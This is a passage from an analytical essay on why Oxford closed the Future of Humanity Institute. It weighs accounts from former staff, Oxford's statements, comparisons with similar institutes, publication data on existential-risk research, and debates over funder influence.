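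The researcher Jan Kulveit described the most serious delay. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic he led a forecasting project that, by Sandberg's figures, reached 10,000 users a day and advised officials from several governments. Kulveit wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. Philanthropists offered to pay, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have used it to hire outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, and nobody can say how much the forecasts would have helped. Kulveit blamed the slow handling of grants "in academia", a milder charge than hostility from one faculty. If he wanted to warn of the second wave in time, he must also have met this obstacle before the freeze or around when it started.

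Sandberg blames FHI as well as the Faculty. He admits that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics", made several serious missteps in dealing with other parts of the university, and had an informal structure that did not adapt well as it grew. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where odd fish can live, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". Because he worked at FHI for 18 years and has reason to defend it, his admissions deserve more weight than his complaints.

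### Colleagues who blamed Bostrom

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh worked as a manager at FHI for four years from 2011. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he predicted that Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty would be "the single biggest" contributor to the outcome. He called this handling "garden variety incompetence", though he later said that he had borrowed the phrase from the person he was answering and would normally have been less blunt.

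ÓhÉigeartaigh supported this with a story from his first year. FHI staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. ÓhÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans, and found that the Faculty could approve nearly all of them if FHI followed the right procedure or told the right person in advance. FHI had not been doing this, which made a lot of extra work for the administrator. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

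The story shows that cooperation was possible in 2011, but ÓhÉigeartaigh had left several years before the freeze. He expected that by then the two sides had become too hostile for friendly meetings to work, and he thought Oxford had also behaved very badly at times. He knew something of the later conflict because he was still working with Oxford to find a solution in 2022.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took Bostrom's side. He argued that Bostrom's refusal to compromise had protected FHI's intellectual independence, and that institutes which accommodated their universities had produced weaker work. ÓhÉigeartaigh replied that intellectual independence had little to do with following a host's procedures or staying on good terms with its administrators. He thought an institute with strange ideas should be easy to deal with in other respects, but Bostrom fought over matters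 as small as fonts and expensive cups. ÓhÉigeartaigh seems to be right, since FHI's research did not require its staff to travel without risk assessments or use Gmail instead of Outlook, and the university criticised them for both. Habryka partly changed his mind after talking privately to other former staff, and warned against remembering the story as one-sided.

*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's November 2024 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, gives another small example. FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly bill. Ough's 2025 chapter, which Bostrom hosts on his website with Ough's permission, does not include this story. But it does include criticism from Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, that the article lacks. She calls Bostrom's leadership autocratic and says his stubbornness suited a philosopher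 better than the head of an institute in a political environment.

Flynn blamed Oxford more than ÓhÉigeartaigh did, writing that "FHI died because Oxford killed it," but he also asked readers to take ÓhÉigeartaigh's view seriously. He compared managing the relationship to being caught between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other. Both men thought FHI had let its administrators work far too hard. ÓhÉigeartaigh added that the institute praised people for exhausting themselves when it should have fixed the underlying problem, which it still could have done while he was there.

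Cotton-Barratt made his criticism in his resignation letter while FHI still existed, so hindsight about the closure cannot have influenced it. He had addressed the letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies, and he later showed it to Ough. It praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but said that he delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff and prioritised his own research over relations with the university. The letter later reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and claimed that it set FHI back administratively by about a year, but Ough does not report him saying that it was wrong.

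### What Oxford has said

The university has issued at least two short statements. In the one it gave to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, which a reader copied into the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team. In the one it sent to Ough, it added that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had closed FHI after doing so. Neither statement gives a specific cause or mentions the freeze. It is also unclear who made the final decision, since FHI named the Faculty, while the statement to Daily Nous attributes the closure to Oxford University as a whole.

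Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) noted that the reasons for the freeze were not public, and that they might concern personnel, administration, funding priorities or dissatisfaction with FHI's research. The reasons still seem not to be public. Timpson declined to comment when Ough approached him, no other named member of the Faculty appears to have given an account, and no minutes of its discussions have come to light. An academic told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, but this academic was from a different department.

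The only specific reason comes second-hand. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has said so little about anything else that its silence is weak evidence. The explanation is plausible, if incomplete, because FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, and Sandberg writes that the Faculty had trouble processing appointments even before the freeze.

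But this cannot be the whole explanation. FHI had donors willing to pay for administration, and a shortage of administrators is normally a reason to hire more. The freeze probably made the shortage worse by limiting FHI's ability to replace people like Singh. The philosopher Richard Chappell thought it extremely unusual for a department to stop one of its institutes from raising money. The Faculty must have had another reason for not wanting FHI to grow, even if only that it no longer trusted FHI's management.

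### Which causes fit the dates

When news of the closure broke, a reader on LessWrong asked whether the 1996 email had led to it. The freeze began more than two years before the email became public and about two years before FTX collapsed, so neither event can explain the freeze. Cotton-Barratt's letter also came too late to explain it, though he was describing habits he had observed over several years.

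The email, the investigation and the collapse of FTX could all have influenced the decision on the contracts in late 2023. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part. He had an obvious interest in that answer, as did the university, which had cleared him only months earlier and would have found it awkward to close his institute over the same email. While the investigation lasted, FHI had no director who could negotiate on its behalf, which may also have done harm. There is less evidence that FTX affected the decision. Its collapse ended any hope of money from Bankman-Fried and embarrassed FHI by association, but none of the people who dealt with the Faculty has cited it as a reason for the closure.

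The remaining explanations are changes that took place between 2018 and 2020. Several former staff pointed to Timpson's arrival as chair. But in 2018 FHI also received its largest grant and started new schemes for young researchers, which made more work for the Faculty. We can't separate the effects of the new chair and the sudden increase in work from the available testimony, and one could easily have made the other worse. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter repeated gossip that the main problem was hiring so many junior people. Another, who had also heard some of the story, replied that this was misleading or only a small part of it.

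Other people suspected a grudge. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose building FHI shared from 2021, told Ough that Oxford had "a weird beef" with effective altruism (EA). An FHI alumnus wondered about jealousy, but neither offered evidence. Hostility to EA is unlikely to be the main reason, because the Faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, another research centre with close links to EA, and it outlived FHI.

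The most likely explanation is that FHI grew faster than the Faculty could or wanted to manage, after years in which Bostrom had done little to earn the Faculty's goodwill. The two institutions also valued different kinds of work, as Niel Bowerman's remark about papers and ideas suggests, so the Faculty had less reason than FHI's donors to think FHI was worth the trouble. This explanation fits the accounts of both Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who differ mainly on how much of the trouble was avoidable. At a farewell gathering, Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning that fewer causes would have been enough.

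### The failed rescue plans

FHI's senior staff spent years looking for a way out of the conflict. They asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and several of them told Ough that the request was badly received. It may have been a mistake, because it involved a donor bypassing the Faculty. Ough does not date the request, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the freeze.

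Another idea was to hire a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom kept control of research. This would have directly addressed the faults that Cotton-Barratt described, and it is not clear why it was never carried out. The staff also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges and held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

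The staff could also have left Oxford, as the AI governance team did in 2021, but they were reluctant to give up an association that had helped make unusual research look respectable. Someone was preparing to leave by August 2023, when Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI, became director of a newly registered company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. By the time FHI closed, Bostrom's website listed him as the company's principal researcher. In the 2024 article, Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the new rules were piling up. FHI was then near its largest size, so it could have taken far more people with it.

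## What the closure shows about the field's academic standing

After FHI closed, people disagreed about whether Oxford had passed judgement on the whole field of existential risk studies or only on one institute.

### Rival readings of the closure

Paul Demarty, who writes for the Marxist newspaper Weekly Worker, came closest to arguing that the field had failed an academic test. In *Death in academia* (Demarty, 2024), he asks what a one per cent chance of nuclear war could mean over centuries, when the answer depends on whether the world then consists of today's states, rival empires or warlords. He thinks that working it out would take a complete theory of social change, and that without one such figures are no better than "numerology". He adds that academic philosophers can discuss these questions as thought experiments, but that they break their own standards of rigour if they act on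 the results.

This criticism is somewhat persuasive against Bostrom's calculations about the next billion years, but much less so against the upper bound on natural extinction, which is based on fossils and survival times. Demarty also admits that he does not know what Oxford's philosophers objected to.

Other hostile commentators wrote mainly about values and scandals. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, calls EA, longtermism and transhumanism "pernicious ideologies" and guesses that Sam Bankman-Fried's disgrace affected Oxford's attitude. It comes closest to a scholarly objection when it recalls that Biopolitical Times once ridiculed Bostrom's gut feeling that there was a 20% chance we live in a simulation. The Guardian's headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and Ough describes the article as a retelling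 of EA's scandals. Émile Torres's charge that eugenics lies behind longtermism is also moral. A university might well want to distance itself from FHI for such reasons, but they are not evidence that other academics had found its research inadequate.

In the EA Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one reader sympathised with Oxford on academic grounds, saying that the line between inquiry and "activistic" research had become blurred at FHI. The reader gave the example of a paper proposing a new British institute for biological security. Another participant answered that social scientists routinely publish policy proposals, many of them far more controversial. The paper seems a poor example, since FHI made the proposal during a pandemic.

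Bostrom and his supporters think the university failed a productive institute. An academic with links to the Faculty told Ough that paperwork had destroyed a "research SAS team". The best evidence for this view is what FHI's people went on to do. According to Ough, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Owain Evans and two research scholars produced a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still use. But some of these people would have done important work anyway, and Ough himself thinks AI governance would have emerged without FHI, though later and with fewer experts.

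Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh attributes the closure to Bostrom's poor handling of relations with the Faculty. That explanation has few implications for the field, and ÓhÉigeartaigh himself stayed in it, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

Another view is that FHI was no longer needed. Shortly before the closure, Bostrom wrote on his website that the work now had much broader support and that FHI had "basically served out its purpose". He complained about stifling bureaucracy in the same passage, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two explanations. Ord said at the farewell gathering that FHI's offspring were alive and well, and that perhaps it was all right if nothing replaced it. This view could comfort people who had just lost their institute, but Sandberg did not fully share it and thought FHI could have achieved far more.

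The closure is evidence about the field's standing only if an institute in a better-regarded field would have been less likely to close. Given the quarrels over hiring, grants and procedure, the Faculty might have lost patience with an institute of this kind whatever it studied. Oxford's statement to Ough also praised FHI's contribution to "this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. The statement may have been merely polite, but a university that wanted to disown the subject probably would not have written it.

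### What happened to similar institutes

| Institute | Host | Main difference from FHI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | More conventional academic publishing | Closed in July 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University of Cambridge | Different university and leadership | Still active in 2025 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | None since 2021 | Narrower subject, no university | Still active in 2025 |
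| Human-Centered AI Lab | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | New staff, focus on human flourishing | Announced in 2024 |

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the most useful comparison because it shared a faculty, a major funder and much of its subject with FHI. A reader in the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* remarked that many of GPI's papers could just as well have come from FHI. GPI began in January 2018 with £2m from Open Philanthropy and another £2m pledged by two private donors, according to the EA Forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further £2,395,000.

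The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) published more conventionally. Its publication list includes papers by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the most selective journals in philosophy. Researchers affiliated with GPI published related work in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. Christian Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023), which is on the list, takes up much the same worry about predicting the far future that Demarty raised. Demarty wrote that academic philosophy could get "no real handle" on these questions, but by then philosophers had been publishing on them in good journals for several years.

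The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI, and its own history gives no reason. Until it closed, its survival had suggested that FHI's problem was its conduct or style of work, not its subject. Ough, writing before the closure, described GPI as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy. In November 2024, *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* (Global Priorities Institute, 2024) set out separate programmes for philosophy, economics and psychology. This is only weak evidence that GPI expected to carry on, since the agendas were meant mainly for researchers elsewhere.

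Eva Vivalt, who was then leaving as GPI's director for personal reasons, acknowledged that funding was less readily available than before, but she objected to exaggerated accounts of the problem. She said GPI had cut back a fellowship mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time. She also saw it as a sign of maturity that most global priorities research now took place at other institutions. Money, a change of leadership, the Faculty's attitude and a belief that the work had spread may each have contributed to the closure. GPI's seven years are still evidence that the Faculty could tolerate the subject, but they no longer show that publishing in good journals is enough to keep an institute open there.

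The Cambridge centre is better evidence that the subject can survive at a leading university. It works on the same risks as FHI did and once shared a grant with it. Oliver Habryka, who thought that institutes produced weaker research when they accommodated their universities, might say that the centre survived by becoming tamer. That would be a criticism of what universities reward, and it would leave open how well FHI's own approach could have survived at a different university.

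The Centre for the Governance of AI's success after leaving Oxford shows that FHI had trained capable people and chosen a subject that mattered. But an independent organisation does not need a university department's approval, so that success is weak evidence of the field's academic standing. Several of FHI's other successors are also outside universities, so even if FHI had served its purpose because its work had spread, much of that work had spread outside academia. Ough reports that Ord joined Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no affiliation to the university, and that Sandberg went to the Mimir Center, an independent institute in Stockholm.

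Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced the Human-Centered AI Lab, which would also belong to the Faculty of Philosophy. The university promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough thought it sounded much like FHI with entirely new staff and more reverence for classical philosophy. His assumption that Oxford meant it as a replacement is a guess, but the announcement does suggest that the Faculty had no objection to large questions about AI. It doesn't show that the Faculty was interested in extinction.

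These institutes differ in too many ways to separate the effects of subject, management and funding, so comparing them cannot show whether a better-managed FHI would still be open. GPI comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it differed from FHI in leadership, publishing habits and exact subject, and it closed too. The Cambridge institute differs from FHI in both university and director. The cases do show that a leading university can host existential risk research for years, even with money from EA donors.

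### The published record

Publications are a more direct test of whether a field exists. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it, so two papers do not look closely related merely because both cite Bostrom.

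The search returned many irrelevant documents, because people also write about an "existential risk" to an industry or a patient. Jehn and colleagues removed documents with few or no links to the rest, as well as whole groups that were off topic. They based their review on the remaining 1,105 documents, which fell into ten groups, including AI, climate change, pandemics, food security and the field's conceptual foundations.

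Output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23% a year. Those counts include some false positives, but a separate collection that researchers sorted by hand shows the same trend. The literature therefore kept growing after the freeze, while FHI shrank.

The authors come from a narrow group. Researchers in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications, roughly three-quarters of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. A small number of people write most of the papers in the groups on foundations and on food security. Many of the most prolific authors work or worked at four organisations, including FHI.

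Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is "firmly established". Some of them have an interest in saying so, since the lead author works at one of those four organisations, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and three others work at the Cambridge centre. Their figures support a more modest conclusion. About 150 documents a year is a small literature, and the field has no journal of its own. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the research. But it misses a lot of work, because AI risk researchers often publish on online forums that academic catalogues omit.

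The most prominent works in the review are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he edited with Milan Ćirković in 2008, and Ord's *The Precipice*. *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. Three of these four works are books, two of them for general readers. FHI researchers wrote much of what the field still cites, but not mainly in the journal articles that the Faculty valued.

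FHI could produce such articles when it wanted to. Its very small team published 40 journal papers early on, at a rate of about two a month. Much later, its researchers contributed to a paper in *Science* on how well different government restrictions had slowed the spread of COVID-19. A philosophy department might not have given either achievement much credit, since philosophers don't build their reputations in *Science*.

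In the online discussion of Sandberg's Final Report, one participant thought the list of selected papers was very short for a department that had run for nearly two decades. Another expected FHI's work to outlast nearly everything else in academic philosophy. A third objected that this confused influence with prestige, because people can use an idea without knowing where it came from, or admire a thinker they would not want to mention in public. That distinction seems right, and it helps to explain how both sides could feel unfairly treated. Ough notes that a British prime minister quoted Ord at the United Nations in 2021, but a politician's speech does not help a philosophy department judge a philosopher's work.

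### Separate risks or shared systems

Carla Cremer, the former research scholar who criticised Bostrom's leadership, also criticised FHI's research. She told Ough that "a good part of it was of low quality" and perhaps harmful to people's understanding of global risk. Her main objection was that FHI sorted existential risks into separate categories, such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She thinks the whole system has one level of risk, and that institutions, powerful actors and the incentives they face raise it.

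Ough illustrates this with diseases that pass from animals to people. Researchers worried about pandemics tend to recommend measures such as better protective equipment. If they looked further into the underlying causes, they would find factory farms, which make such diseases more common because the owners take the profits while everyone shares the danger. People at FHI usually reply that studying underlying causes is legitimate but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institution.

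A simple example shows when Cremer's approach would help. Suppose three independent hazards each have a 2% chance of striking this century, and a fragile food system would turn half of such events into global catastrophes. The total risk is then about 3%. Preventing one hazard reduces it to 2%, but halving the food system's fragility reduces it to 1.5%. If one of the hazards is an AI that deliberately takes control, however, better food stores will do little to stop it. Separate treatment therefore makes more sense for AI, the risk FHI came to care about most, than for volcanoes or crop diseases.

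The field has since moved some way towards Cremer's position. Jehn and colleagues describe *The Precipice* as one of the clearest examples of the older approach, in which researchers assess each hazard separately. Newer work borrows from the study of ordinary disasters and also covers who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and how societies respond. Sandberg co-wrote *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) with a group that included Luke Kemp, who has also written with Cremer. FHI had studied shared weaknesses in insurers' models years earlier, so Cremer's description does not fit everything it did.

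Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, gave Ough a more favourable assessment. He contrasted FHI's years of academic work with the comments of Stephen Hawking, Jared Diamond and Steven Pinker, who have all written about humanity's prospects without becoming experts. FHI and Bostrom, he said, had backed up their prominence "with significant research". Baum is well placed to judge because he is one of the field's two most prolific authors, and he does not agree with FHI about everything. He considers its picture of a single AI breaking out and taking over the world outmoded, though he thought calling it a mistake was a little harsh. He and Cremer could both be right, because he was comparing FHI with famous writers working outside their subjects, which is an undemanding standard, while she was comparing it with what good risk research could be.

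### Did the funders shape the field?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp had argued more broadly that a "techno-utopian approach", combining transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism, had too much influence on the study of existential risk. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what sort of future would be best. They also called for a more varied group of researchers and more democratic control over what the field recommends.

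In a post that accompanied the paper, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop its publication because they feared offending EA funders. She and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Some people they consulted had replied that EA already welcomed criticism and that the approach the paper criticized did not dominate the field. Fear of a funder can keep people quiet even if the funder would not have punished them, but a report of private conversations cannot show how common such fear was.

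Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues reached a related conclusion about AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that the community's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other, because people join through organisations that share a set of concerns and then produce work that gives others a reason to join. A defender could answer that most new fields start as small communities of people who agree that a problem matters, and that close ties do not make their findings false. This is fair, but close ties are also a good reason to want referees from outside the community.

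Funders clearly chose topics, as the terms of FHI's largest grant show, but that is different from determining conclusions. Jehn and colleagues find that about a quarter of the field's publications each year are about AI, while ecosystem collapse gets little attention and publications on nuclear war do not form a group of their own. Money is not the only explanation, since nuclear war and ecology already had their own research communities, and early researchers on existential risk were interested in AI before Open Philanthropy began funding the field.

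The evidence that funders determined conclusions is much weaker. David Thorstad was a researcher at the Global Priorities Institute when he published "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", which attacks the usual case for prioritising existential risk. The institute also lists his "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which disputes an idea behind many fears about AI. Open Philanthropy had helped to found the institute, and also paid for much of the FHI programme in which Cremer had been a research scholar.

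Neither case shows that every junior researcher felt equally free. A funder can also influence a field's conclusions without interfering in any paper, by hiring people who already agree with it. If most of the jobs go to researchers who think AI is the greatest danger, most of the papers will probably reflect that view. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Jehn and colleagues have published their data and code, so as a first step someone could add each paper's source of funding and check whether researchers with other backers reach different conclusions about the same risks.
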